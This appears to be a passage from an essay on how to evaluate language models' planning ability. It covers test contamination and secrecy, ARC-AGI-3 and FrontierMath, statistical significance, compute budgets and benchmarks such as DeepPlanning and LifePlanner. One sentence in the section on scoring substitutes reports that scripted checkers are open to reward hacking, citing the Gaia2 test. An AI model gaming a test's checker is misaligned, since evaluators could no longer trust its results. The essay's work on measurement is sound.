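Belcamino and colleagues conclude that the model depended heavily on the surface form of the text. That is probably right, but one domain accounts for most of the drop in each case. Without Maintenance, the renamed version averages 79.3%, compared with 81.2% for the standard one. Without Blocksworld, the compact version averages 79.8%, compared with 82.1% for the standard one. The standard model's Blocksworld score went from 96% to 50% to 90% over its three passes, and the researchers report a single run of each version, so a large drop in one domain could be partly due to chance in training.

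The last variant started from the compact version after one training pass, when it solved 51.9% of the tasks. The model then wrote several plans for each task and was rewarded mainly for plans that VAL accepted, whether or not they matched Probe's. This fixed the poor results on Blocksworld but left Parking at 14%, compared with 62% for the fully trained compact version. Results on the new domains did not improve.

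The result from one small model may not hold for the best current models. DeepSeek-R1 has about 400 times as many parameters. The small model also learned to write its plan straight away, within 2,048 tokens, while a reasoning model may write tens of thousands of tokens first. The researchers suggest that planning ability might transfer only after training on many more domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro did solve some Rovers tasks in the comparison by Corrêa and colleagues, though its training data may well have included that domain.

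The study shows that a model can score above 80% on new instances and have no useful ability in new domains. A developer who reports results only on new instances of familiar domains therefore hasn't shown whether the model can plan in new domains, whatever the model's size.

### Endless tasks or secret ones

Unseen tasks can come from a generator, which makes them on demand, or from a collection that someone has written and kept secret.

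In *BeyondBench*, Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) built generators for 44 kinds of problem, including Sudoku and the Tower of Hanoi. Each generator produces a problem from some settings and a random number, and the researchers estimate that each kind has more than 10¹⁵ possible problems. If a model's training data contained 10¹² problems of one kind, the chance that a new problem of that kind matched one of them would be at most 1 in 1,000.

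That calculation depends on an accurate count of the possible problems. One passage of the paper gives a count of just "exceeding 10¹²" for two of the puzzles, and with 10¹² possible problems the same calculation guarantees nothing. Many of the problems may also be the same puzzle with different labels. Twelve discs can sit on three pegs in 3¹² = 531,441 ways, so relabelling the pegs probably accounts for much of the 10¹⁸ that the researchers count for the Tower of Hanoi.

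Srivastava and colleagues limit their guarantee to exact copies. They count learning a general strategy from similar problems as genuine learning, which their test is meant to measure. This is reasonable for a claim about the Tower of Hanoi but isn't enough for one about planning in general, because tasks from one generator share a pattern and a developer can run a public generator as often as it likes. For example, Belcamino and colleagues' small model did well on new tasks from the generator that had made its training data.

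A private test set avoids this problem but becomes less secret each time it is used. The best commercial models run only on their developers' computers, so every test reveals the tasks to the company with the most to gain from seeing them. Evaluators can run models with downloadable weights on their own machines, which keeps the tasks private.

### How ARC Prize guards its tests

The ARC Prize Foundation's newest test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models and 55 fully private ones for the foundation's own competition. The foundation made the private games harder than the public ones and deliberately unlike them.

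Under its testing policy, ARC Prize requires every company whose model it tests to agree not to retain any data from the semi-private tasks. It also leaves web search off, because a search query could leak a task. ARC Prize still acknowledges that "limited leakage over time" is possible, and it plans to replace the whole test about once a year. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the fully private tasks of the previous test, ARC-AGI-2, as only "theoretically free from leakage".

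The foundation believes that developers have undermined its earlier secret sets without seeing them, intentionally or not. A company can have a model invent and solve puzzles similar to the public ones, check the answers with a program, and train on the successful reasoning, repeating this millions of times. As evidence, the foundation cites a reasoning trace in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the test's standard numbering of colours, although the prompt mentioned neither the numbering nor the test's name. The trace shows that the model had learned the format, but it is weaker evidence of mass training on similar puzzles, because the model could have learned the numbering from the public puzzles, which had been online since 2019.

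To detect leaks, ARC Prize compares scores on public and semi-private tasks. If the gap narrows over time, the semi-private set may have leaked. Interpreting the gap requires knowing which set is harder, but the foundation's documents are inconsistent on this. Its April 2026 paper describes the public games as materially easier than the private ones, while its testing policy describes them as harder than the semi-private ones and accepts a gap of up to 15 percentage points. The gap also closes when a model approaches 100% on both sets, whether or not any tasks have leaked.

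An evaluator cannot check whether a developer is honoring a no-retention agreement, and sometimes the developer won't agree to one. In June 2026 Anthropic required all users of its new model, Claude Fable 5, to let it keep prompts and outputs for 30 days. ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on those terms, as DeepLearning.AI reported in *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. In September Anthropic introduced an option for business customers that it presented as equal in privacy to keeping no data, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention*. That option would remove the objection if evaluators can use it.

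The foundation takes donations and computing credits from AI companies, so its independence depends partly on its rules. It discloses its donors and keeps staff with a stake in a company out of decisions about that company's models. It publishes results within 30 days of a model's release, or within 30 days of the end of testing if the model is already released, and sponsors cannot delay publication.

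### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, no leading model scored above 1%. In September it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games with two harnesses and published the scores in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The standard harness is the same for every company's model and lets the model carry forward notes it writes. The provider's harness uses OpenAI's own memory features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense the history when it gets long.

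| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The harness made more difference than the reasoning effort. Astra scored higher with OpenAI's memory features and no reasoning effort than with maximum effort in the standard harness. Each figure comes from one run, which may be why "none" scored higher than "low" in the middle column. The runs cost between $17,332 and $49,791 each, although ARC Prize's policy sets a limit of $10,000.

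In July, OpenAI had complained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and, in long games, the oldest moves too. With both problems fixed, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in the higher number, but its complaint is fair if the claim being tested is about the product people use.

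Comparing scores across the two harnesses is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces how Astra's 99.9% spread alongside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, though only Sol's score came from the standard harness. TNW had printed the comparison itself. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a very large gain in a short time.

These percentages depend on both the levels a model completed and the number of actions it took, so they are not shares of games solved. Each completed level scores (h/a)², where h is the number of actions in the human baseline and a is the number the model took. A model that takes ten times as many actions as the baseline gets 1% for the level. Later levels count for more in the total. A total of 62.7% could therefore mean that a model finished every level with about 26% more actions than the baseline, or that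 it matched the baseline on some levels and never finished the others.

Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels when run with the provider's harness at maximum effort. The baseline is the median number of actions among people who completed the level. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation accepted a game if at least two of them finished it, so the median on the hardest levels may be based on very few players.

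These scores depend on other abilities besides planning. A PDDL task states the rules and the goal, whereas in ARC-AGI-3 the model has to discover both by playing. ARC Prize says the games test four abilities together: exploration, modelling, goal-setting, and planning and execution. A model that fails may have planned badly, misunderstood the rules, pursued the wrong goal or forgotten what it had learned. Astra's gain from the memory features shows how much forgetting can matter. The model was the same in both columns, so a difference in underlying planning ability cannot explain the gap.

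Giving a model the rules and goal of the same games in writing would be one way to isolate planning. Any remaining failures would mostly be failures to plan or to keep track of the state. It would also matter whether the model did the planning itself or wrote a program to do it. In a separate test with a code sandbox, Astra wrote its own search programs, including a maze solver, and ARC Prize treats that result as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

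The secrecy of the games also has limits. OpenAI's servers had already handled semi-private games when the foundation tested GPT-5.4 for the March launch. There is no sign that OpenAI kept them, but outsiders can rely only on the agreement. Secrecy also doesn't rule out training on similar games. The private games differ from the public ones by design, so it is harder, though still possible, to explain a near-perfect score by such training.

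### Who owns the test

An evaluator can also lose control of a test before anyone runs it. The best-documented case is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. It doesn't test planning, but a planning test could be set up the same way.

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024 without mentioning that OpenAI had paid for it. Epoch AI later explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that its contract required OpenAI's permission to disclose the funding, and that many of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about it. OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had the statements and solutions for all but 50, a planned holdout set for which it would get only the statements. Epoch AI could test any company's model and publish the results, but could not show the problems to others without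 OpenAI's written permission.

OpenAI reported a record score on FrontierMath for its o3 model. An Epoch AI statement, quoted in the forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, mentions a "verbal agreement" that OpenAI would not train on the benchmark material. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI's score was accurate. But he added that "Epoch can't vouch for it until we independently evaluate the model" on the holdout set, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. A later forum post, *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, noted that no holdout results seemed to be public yet.

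A planning test has to keep its tasks secret, not just their solutions. For most planning tasks, anyone who has the task file can run a classical planner and get a plan within seconds, so withholding only the solutions would give almost no protection. Doing so gives some protection in mathematics, where a solution can take an expert days.

Mistakes in private test sets are also harder to find because few people can inspect the problems. In May 2026 Epoch AI announced on its page *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark's problems. The corrected version, released on 12 June, fixed 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350, according to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Scores from before and after that date are not comparable. Planning tests are less prone to such errors because a planner and VAL can confirm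 beforehand that each task has a valid plan.

Epoch AI has since tried a test whose answers could not leak because nobody had them yet. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents 68 problems that were still open in August 2026, written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. A planning version would consist of large tasks that no planner has solved, and VAL would check any plan that a model finds.

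### Keeping both the test and the model secret

Developers don't want to hand over their models to evaluators, who don't want to hand over their tasks either. Two technologies could help with this in principle.

A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer's processor and memory that even the machine's owner cannot read. Both sides first agree on a program that runs the model on the tasks, checks the plans and releases only the score. The enclave then produces a signed fingerprint of the program it has loaded. If the fingerprint matches the agreed program, the developer sends in the encrypted model and the evaluator sends in the encrypted tasks. Planning suits this arrangement because VAL can score the plans without a human judge. Both sides still have to trust the chip's maker and hope that nobody finds a way to read what is inside the enclave. The evaluator also needs some assurance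 that the model in the enclave is the one the developer sells.

A cryptographic proof can give that assurance without special hardware. The developer publishes a commitment to its model, a short code that ties it to specific weights without revealing them. Each answer then comes with a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model produced it, which reveals nothing else about the model. This protects only the model, because the developer still sees the tasks. Hiding the tasks as well requires computing on encrypted data, which is far slower still.

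Chip makers already sell processors with enclaves, and cryptographers have produced proofs for the output of language models, but proving long reasoning takes a great deal of computation. The safeguards described in ARC Prize's policy and Epoch AI's account of FrontierMath are agreements and withheld material. Neither document mentions enclaves or proofs.

Any evaluator can take a precaution that requires fewer resources. Before testing, it writes new domains, generates the tasks and publishes a fingerprint of the files. It then tests all the models within a few days and releases everything, so anyone can confirm that the tasks match the fingerprint and run VAL on the plans again. Developers see the tasks too late to train on them for that round, but the evaluator has to write new domains for the next one.

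## How large a difference shows an improvement

Even on tasks that no model has seen, luck affects the score. The tasks are a sample of those the evaluator could have written, and a language model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Two equally good planners will therefore rarely get the same score. Before concluding that one model plans better than another, an evaluator has to work out how large a gap luck alone could produce.

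### The error in a score

The standard error of a score is its typical distance from the score the system would get on an unlimited number of similar tasks. If a system solves a share s of n independent tasks, the standard error is √(s(1 − s)/n), and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score. In the comparison by Corrêa and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 tasks, or 68.1%, with a standard error of 2.5 points and a 95% interval from 63% to 73%. Scorpion Maidu solved 234, or 65.0%, with the same standard error.

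For two systems tested on separate samples of tasks, the standard error of the gap is √(SE_A² + SE_B²), or about 3.5 points here. The gap is 3.1 points, so z, the gap divided by its standard error, is 0.87. Evaluators usually call a gap significant if z is at least 1.96. Two equally good planners would differ by 3.1 points or more about 38% of the time.

### Counting the disagreements

That calculation doesn't use the fact that both systems attempted the same 360 tasks. A hard task tends to be hard for both, so comparing the systems task by task removes some of the effect of luck in which tasks the evaluator generated.

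McNemar's test compares two systems on the same tasks when each result is either right or wrong. Let b be the number of tasks that only the first system solved and c the number that only the second solved. The test ignores tasks that both solved or both failed. If the systems are equally good, each remaining task is like a coin toss, so the difference b − c has a standard deviation of √(b + c), and the test statistic is z = (b − c)/√(b + c). When there are few disagreements, an exact version of the test uses the coin-toss probabilities directly.

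Corrêa and colleagues published totals for each domain but not yet the results for each task, so b and c, the numbers of tasks that only the model or only the planner solved, are unknown. The totals do set minimums for them. In Childsnack, for example, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 tasks and the planner 23, so they must have disagreed on at least 21. Over all eight domains there were at least 79 disagreements, 45 in the model's favour and 34 in the planner's. McNemar's z is therefore at most 11/√79, or about 1.24, and the model's lead is not significant. This calculation uses the published totals, and the paper reports no significance test.

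The result is consistent with the claim in the paper's title that language models rival the best planners, but it doesn't prove that the two are equal. To show equality, an evaluator has to choose a margin in advance, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does, and then check that the whole interval lies within it. These totals could not show that the two systems are within 5 points of each other, because even the narrowest possible interval extends beyond 7 points.

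The same method works for other pairs in the study. For each pair, z is lowest when the number of disagreements is the largest that the totals permit, and highest when it is the smallest.

| Comparison | Gap in tasks | Possible disagreements | Possible z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Scorpion Maidu | 11 | 79 to 225 | 0.73 to 1.24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro | 12 | 16 to 174 | 0.91 to 3.00 |
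| Gemini 3.1 Pro, original and renamed tasks | 14 | 22 to 180 | 1.04 to 2.98 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 | 40 | 40 to 190 | 2.90 to 6.32 |
| GPT-5, original and renamed tasks | 53 | 53 to 187 | 3.88 to 7.28 |

GPT-5 did worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro, and worse on renamed tasks than on the originals, by margins that chance can't easily explain. The improvement from Gemini 3 Pro to 3.1 Pro is less clear. A developer might announce a gain of 12 tasks as progress, but it is statistically significant only if there were at most 36 tasks that one model solved and the other didn't.

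*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models and found that the standard error of the difference between two models' scores on the same tasks is usually close to that of a single model's score. This can serve as a rule of thumb when task-level results are missing. By that rule, the two Gemini models would have disagreed on about 78 tasks, giving a z of about 1.4. The improvement may be real, but this test probably doesn't show it.

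### Eight domains are a small sample

All these calculations treat the 360 tasks as independent, although they come in eight groups of 45. A model with a good routine for Childsnack will solve most of the tasks in that group, so those 45 results contain less information than 45 unrelated ones.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a formula for test questions that come in groups. It adds up the results within each group, then measures how much the totals vary. On one reading test with many questions per passage, the corrected standard error was about three times the uncorrected one. The formula gives a standard error of about 9 points for the 3.1-point gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Scorpion Maidu. This figure is rough because there are only eight domains, and the organisers of the planning competition did not pick them at random.

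Whether to use the larger error depends on the claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the fixed set but not on the population. For a claim about new tasks from these same eight domains, the evaluator can hold the domains fixed, and z is then at most about 1.48. For a claim about planning in general, the evaluator needs the 9-point error, and adding domains would reduce it, but adding tasks per domain would hardly do so.

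### Running the test more than once

Wang splits the variance in test results into two parts, one from which tasks are in the test and one from how the model happens to answer. Averaging K attempts at each task divides the second part by K and leaves the first unchanged. In paired comparisons of language models, Wang usually found the second part to be larger, so repeated runs are often worthwhile. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models scoring near 50% must differ by about 11 points to show an improvement with separate samples, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with pairing and averaging over many attempts.

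*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, also recommends several trials per task. The network warns that answers vary even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness, partly because of how providers process requests in batches. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because this changes the model's behaviour and can increase the differences between tasks.

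The Corrêa study used single attempts, at a temperature of 0.1 for all models but GPT-5, so it doesn't show how much a second run would have changed the scores. An evaluator can find out by running one model twice and analysing the runs as if they came from two different models. If the analysis often finds a significant difference, its error bars are too small. Such errors seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites Messing (2026) as finding that typical reported standard errors are 40 to 60% too small.

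### How many tasks a 5-point gain needs

An evaluator can calculate the necessary number of tasks before the test. Let δ be the true gap and V the variance of the difference in score on a single task. To have an 80% chance of finding the gap, while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none, the test needs about n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V/δ² tasks. With one attempt per task, V equals the share of tasks on which the systems disagree, minus δ². For a gain from 65 to 70%, this gives:

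| Design | Tasks needed |
|---|---|
| Separate tasks for each system | about 1,370 each |
| Same tasks, systems disagree on 40% | about 1,250 |
| Same tasks, systems disagree on 20% | about 620 |
| Same tasks, systems disagree on 10% | about 310 |

These numbers apply only if the tasks are independent, so a test with only a few domains would need more tasks. The number of tasks needed also grows with the square of the precision, so detecting a 2.5-point gain would take roughly four times as many.

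Under the assumptions in Miller's example, detecting a 3-point gap between two models takes 727 questions, not the 969 he reports. He assumes that each model's chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, with a correlation of 0.5 between the models. The variance of the difference is then 1/12, but he uses 1/9. The corrected figure still leaves out the random variation in a model's answers to the same question. With that variation included, a test of 360 tasks could reliably detect a gap of about 9.5 points with one attempt per task, and about 5 points with ten.

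### Correcting for many comparisons

A 5% risk of a false alarm applies to each comparison, so in 20 independent comparisons between equally good systems, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The Holm correction therefore requires stronger evidence. It ranks the p-values (the probabilities of a result at least this extreme if there is no real difference) and tests the smallest against 0.05/20, the next against 0.05/19, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

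Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues made 20 such comparisons between ways of prompting a model, each on the same 40 solvable tasks. The smallest p-value therefore had to be at most 0.0025. If a new prompt gains m tasks and loses none, the exact McNemar p-value is 2 × (1/2)ᵐ, which is 0.0039 for nine tasks and 0.0020 for ten. A new prompt therefore had to solve at least 10 more of the 40 tasks, a gain of 25 percentage points, for the improvement to be statistically significant.

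When asked to reason in writing, GPT-4o solved nine more tasks but failed one that it had solved without this instruction. The 20-point improvement has a p-value of 0.02, which would be significant for a single comparison but not as one of 20. The researchers rightly say that the gain may still be real, given how small the test was.

If a developer tries ten prompts on the test tasks and publishes only the best score, part of that score is luck. The International Network recommends choosing prompts and settings on one set of tasks and reporting results on another. It calls not doing this one of the most common and consequential mistakes.

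### Budgets

A difference in scores that is too large to be luck may still arise because one system had more time, tokens or attempts. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK's AI Security Institute tested agents at a range of token budgets. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25%. If a score is still rising when the tokens run out, it is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

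The token budget also affects how fast models seem to improve. AISI estimates the length of cyber task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes 80% of the time. For one recent model, this rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens, and the trend across a year of releases was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. A developer could therefore make a new model look like a modest or a dramatic advance by choosing the budget.

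AISI did not test formal planning, so it isn't clear how far its findings carry over to it. The institute found the largest gains where an agent can check its work, for instance by running code, and little gain on a medical test. A model writing a plan from PDDL without tools can check each step only in its own reasoning.

### The best of several attempts

When VAL selects among a model's attempts at each task, the gain in coverage from extra attempts depends on how the model's probability of success varies across tasks. If the model solves task i with probability pᵢ, at least one of k independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ, and expected coverage is the average of these probabilities over the tasks. The table shows three models that all score 50% with one attempt.

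| Chance of success on each task | 1 attempt | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% on every task | 50% | 75% | 97% | 99.9% |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 100% | 50% | 67% | 83% | 91% |
| Certain on half the tasks, impossible on the rest | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If two identical models both matched the middle row, a developer who compared the newer model's best of two attempts with the older model's single attempt would report a 17-point gain. Running each task once doesn't show which row a model resembles, so the evaluator has to run each task several times. If c of n attempts at a task succeed, 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k) estimates the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n.

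Classical planners benefit from extra attempts too. Adding up the best planner's score in each domain of the Corrêa study gives 253 solved tasks, compared with 245 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Running all three planners on every task and keeping any valid plan would therefore have solved at least 253, using at most 90 minutes of processor time per task. Several attempts by Gemini might also have raised its score.

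### Reporting an equal-budget comparison

If one model costs more to run, giving both models the same number of attempts gives the more expensive one a larger budget. Suppose a new model costs three times as much per attempt as the old one. For the same money, the old model could make three attempts at each task. Keeping the best of the three would raise a score of 50% to 75% if its chances of solving each task are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. The new model would then have to solve more than 75% of the tasks in one attempt to be better value. In the Arizona group's tests, o1-preview cost about 65 times as much per task as GPT-4o, so equal spending would have allowed GPT-4o about 65 attempts at each task.

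Money is the easiest unit to compare across companies, though prices change and include a profit margin. Tokens are a poor unit for comparing models that divide text differently, and classical planners don't use them. Elapsed time favours systems run on more processors. A careful report gives coverage at several budgets in a stated unit, with the number of attempts, the time limit and an interval for each score. If one system leads at every budget tested, the choice of budget doesn't matter within that range. If the leader changes with the budget, the evaluator has to state the budget at which the new model becomes better.

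Evaluators should report results with tools separately. If a model can run code or call a planner, the fair comparison is with an older model that has the same tools, or with the planner alone.

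## Planning tests in everyday language and with agents

People who hear that a new model plans better are likely to think of trips, meetings and errands on the web, but a score on PDDL tasks may be a poor guide to how well it plans those. A PDDL file already supplies much of the information that an everyday planner has to find or interpret. Someone planning a trip, for example, has to find out when the trains run, work out what the traveller means by a quiet hotel and notice that the museum is closed on Mondays. Researchers have therefore built many tests in plain language, often with tools for looking things up. The survey *PLANET* (2025) sorts planning tests for language models into seven kinds, including web navigation, scheduling and everyday task automation.

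An evaluator who tests planning outside PDDL usually lacks the transition function γ, which determines whether each action is allowed. If a database lists opening hours, a program can reject a visit to a closed museum. But it can't check whether 20 minutes is long enough to change trains with two small children, because nobody has written that down. Without an exact model of the task, the evaluator also can't prove that a request is impossible.

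### Substitutes for a plan validator

| Scoring method | What it checks | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Script or answer key | The end state or final plan, against rules or a reference answer | It misses a forbidden step along the way, or rejects a good plan that differs from the reference |
| Language model as judge | Whatever the judge's instructions describe | It gives different verdicts on the same plan, or makes the same mistakes as the model it judges |
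| Hidden formal model | Every action, as VAL does | It covers only tasks that someone has written in PDDL, and the plain-language version may not match |

Scripts are common in agent tests, including the long software tasks of the evaluator METR. A script that inspects only the end state doesn't show how the agent got there. If an agent booked the right flight with someone else's saved card, a script that looks for the booking would pass it. If the booking is missing, the script doesn't show whether the plan was bad or a web page failed to load. Scripts are also open to reward hacking, as happened with the assistant test Gaia2.

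### Answer keys for trips and meetings

TravelPlanner, by Xie and colleagues, is one of two tests from 2024 whose approach later tests followed. In it, a model looks up travel information with tools and then writes an itinerary. In *DeepPlanning*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) object that TravelPlanner works with days rather than minutes and that its limits on the trip as a whole are too coarse. An itinerary could then look fine day by day and still contain an impossible connection.

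Natural Plan, from Zheng and colleagues, has three tasks. A model must find a free slot in several people's calendars, arrange to meet friends who are each available at a certain place and time, or order a list of cities so that a direct flight connects each to the next. Each task has a single reference answer. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue that these tasks are closer to constraint satisfaction, choosing values for a few unknowns so that every condition holds, than to planning. A model solving them has less need to track how each action changes the situation.

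La Malfa and colleagues tested newer models on Natural Plan, alone and in a system where the model writes the task in PDDL and a classical planner solves it. The table shows the percentage of answers that matched the reference, averaged over three runs of 50 tasks.

| Model | Calendar scheduling | Meeting planning | Trip planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 alone | 82.9 | 85.3 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.4 with a planner | 85.3 | 81.3 | 3.3 |
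| Gemini 3 Flash alone | 93.0 | 84.4 | 98.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash with a planner | 93.0 | 84.0 | 98.0 |

Two models that score about the same in meeting planning differ by 93 points in trip planning. This gap is suspicious, so the researchers read the answers. They found that the answer key counts a travel day as a day in both cities. Stays of 4, 3 and 5 days then fit into a 10-day trip, because the two travel days count twice. If a travel day counts only for the city the traveller is leaving, the same stays need 12 days and the task has no solution. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini counted the second way, which lowered their scores.

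The runs with a planner support this explanation for GPT-5.4. A classical planner's plan always fits the PDDL files the planner receives. With one, GPT-5.4 scored between 90% and 100% on four sets of PlanBench tasks but only 3.3% on trips, so the problem was probably how the model read the request. The travel days may not explain the whole gap, though, because GPT-5.4 without a planner also scored 47 to 90 points below Gemini 3 Flash on the PlanBench tasks, which have no travel days to count.

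Some calendar tasks have the opposite fault. Several slots suit everyone, but the answer key lists only one, so a model that picks another is marked wrong. A short program that accepted any slot meeting the stated conditions would have fixed this. The trip tasks need to state their convention more clearly, because no checker can fairly grade a model that interpreted the question differently.

### Code that checks a whole itinerary

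DeepPlanning contains 120 travel tasks, each in Chinese and English, and 120 shopping tasks in English. The model works in an offline copy of a travel or shopping site, which it can query only through the tools provided. A travel task has about 7,700 database records on average.

Zhang and colleagues built each task backwards from its solution. They started with basic details, such as two cities and a date, and added personal wishes, such as a flight after 7 a.m. They then added obstacles that a model can discover only by using the tools: an attraction closed on the chosen day, a flight with too few seats, or a coupon that makes a more expensive item cheaper overall. Finally, they adjusted the database so that exactly one best solution remained. A language model turned the conditions into a conversational request, which people checked.

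For travel tasks, code checks the itinerary on 21 points in eight groups, including opening hours, overlapping times and correct sums. An itinerary is fully correct only if it passes all 21 and meets every personal wish. For shopping tasks, code compares the final cart with the reference cart. The table gives percentages from January 2026, averaged over four runs.

| Model | Travel: groups of checks passed | Travel: all wishes met | Travel: fully correct | Shopping: fully correct |
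|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 88.5 | 83.3 | 35.0 | 54.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, reasoning | 79.3 | 70.9 | 22.7 | 45.0 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 78.7 | 65.9 | 18.9 | 44.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.1 | 57.7 | 5.9 | 51.7 |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 54.3 | 29.9 | 0.4 | 8.6 |

These scores predate GPT-6 Astra and other current models, so they can't be used to judge what the best models can do now. Claims about planning ability also depend heavily on the reasoning setting. GPT-5.2 averaged 44.6% over the two domains with high reasoning and 4.5% with none.

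Most of the gap between 88.5% and 35.0% follows from simple arithmetic, because a score that requires meeting many conditions at once will be low even if the errors are unrelated. Zhang and colleagues instead take the gap as a sign that models cannot combine correct parts into a coherent whole. If GPT-5.2 passed each of the eight groups 88.5% of the time, independently, it would pass all eight in 0.885⁸ ≈ 38% of the tasks, and would both pass all eight and meet all the wishes in about 31%. The actual figure, 35.0%, is slightly higher than 31%.

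The researchers' analysis of 140 failed attempts by Claude Opus 4.5 is better evidence for their view. The most common errors concerned the plan as a whole, such as overlapping times or a poor combination of items and coupons. The researchers counted 101 of these errors in 80 failed travel attempts and 52 in 60 failed shopping attempts. In travel, the model also often missed conditions it could have found in the data, such as the number of seats left.

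DeepPlanning comes from Alibaba's Qwen team, whose own models are in the ranking, so it is not third-party evidence about them. Its code and data are public, so outsiders can rerun it, and two details are worth checking. An Alibaba model, Qwen-Plus, converts each itinerary into a fixed format before the code checks it, so conversion errors are possible here too. Also, Gemini 3 Flash's shopping score is 60.0% in the paper's text, the highest of any model, but 51.7% in the results table, which is below GPT-5.2.

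### Language models as judges

Code can't easily check whether a café is good for a long talk. *LifePlanner* (Dong, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to check such conditions. The test covers about 10 square kilometres of city, with more than 3,600 places and about 200,000 posts and comments from the Chinese social network RedNote. In one example, a driver is on the way to meet a friend who wants to stop somewhere with short-legged dogs and then watch the sunset by a lake. The model being tested has to identify the places from people's posts, check the opening hours and find the shortest drive.

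The test has 667 tasks at three levels of difficulty. Across ten models, the average pass rate fell from 89.4% for a single lookup to 57.7% for several lookups and 40.2% for tasks with extra conditions and preferences. This hardest level includes very different kinds of task. The breakdown below is calculated from each model's published scores at that level.

| Kind of task | Tasks | Average of ten models | Best model |
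|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about places | 35 | 75% | 94.3% (GLM-5.1) |
| Finding something nearby | 35 | 43% | 54.3% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) |
| Choosing stops on a route | 31 | 24% | 38.7% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) |
| Designing a trip | 35 | 17% | 28.6% (GPT-5.4) |

GPT-5.4 led in trip design by only one task, solving 10 of 35 while four other models solved 9. The paper's overall scores are best ignored because they don't follow from the scores beside them. They place GPT-5.4 (57.9%) behind the much smaller Qwen3.5-27B (59.4%), a ranking the researchers cite as evidence that size matters less than how a model plans. A plain average of the eleven published scores puts GPT-5.4 ahead, 62% to 60%.

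LifePlanner allowed models 30 tool calls per task, while GPT-5.2 made about 224 per travel task in DeepPlanning. Some LifePlanner failures came from running out of calls, so a larger allowance might raise the scores. More searching would not fix every failure, since Qwen3.5-27B used 191,000 tokens per task and did worse on routes and trips than GLM-5.1, which used 75,000.

To pass, a plan needs the right places in the right order and an average score above 0.9 from three judges (GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GLM-5.1). GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.1 are also among the models tested, so they help grade their own plans. But a lenient judge cannot pass a plan alone, because the three scores must total more than 2.7 and any judge can fail a plan by giving it 0.7 or less.

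To choose the judges, Dong and colleagues took the 100 answers on which three trial judges disagreed most, had people score them, and kept the candidate models whose scores were closest to the human ones. This shows that the chosen judges were better than the other candidates, but they may still be wrong quite often on such hard answers.

La Malfa and colleagues measured how consistently a language model judges the same answers. GPT-5-mini marked one set of GPT-5.4's answers three times. Because it had the reference answers, it only had to decide whether two plans matched, not solve the tasks. The table shows the difference between the highest and lowest of the three success rates, in percentage points.

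| Task set | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.4 with a planner |
|---|---|---|
| Depots | 6.0 | 10.0 |
| Logistics | 10.0 | 0.0 |
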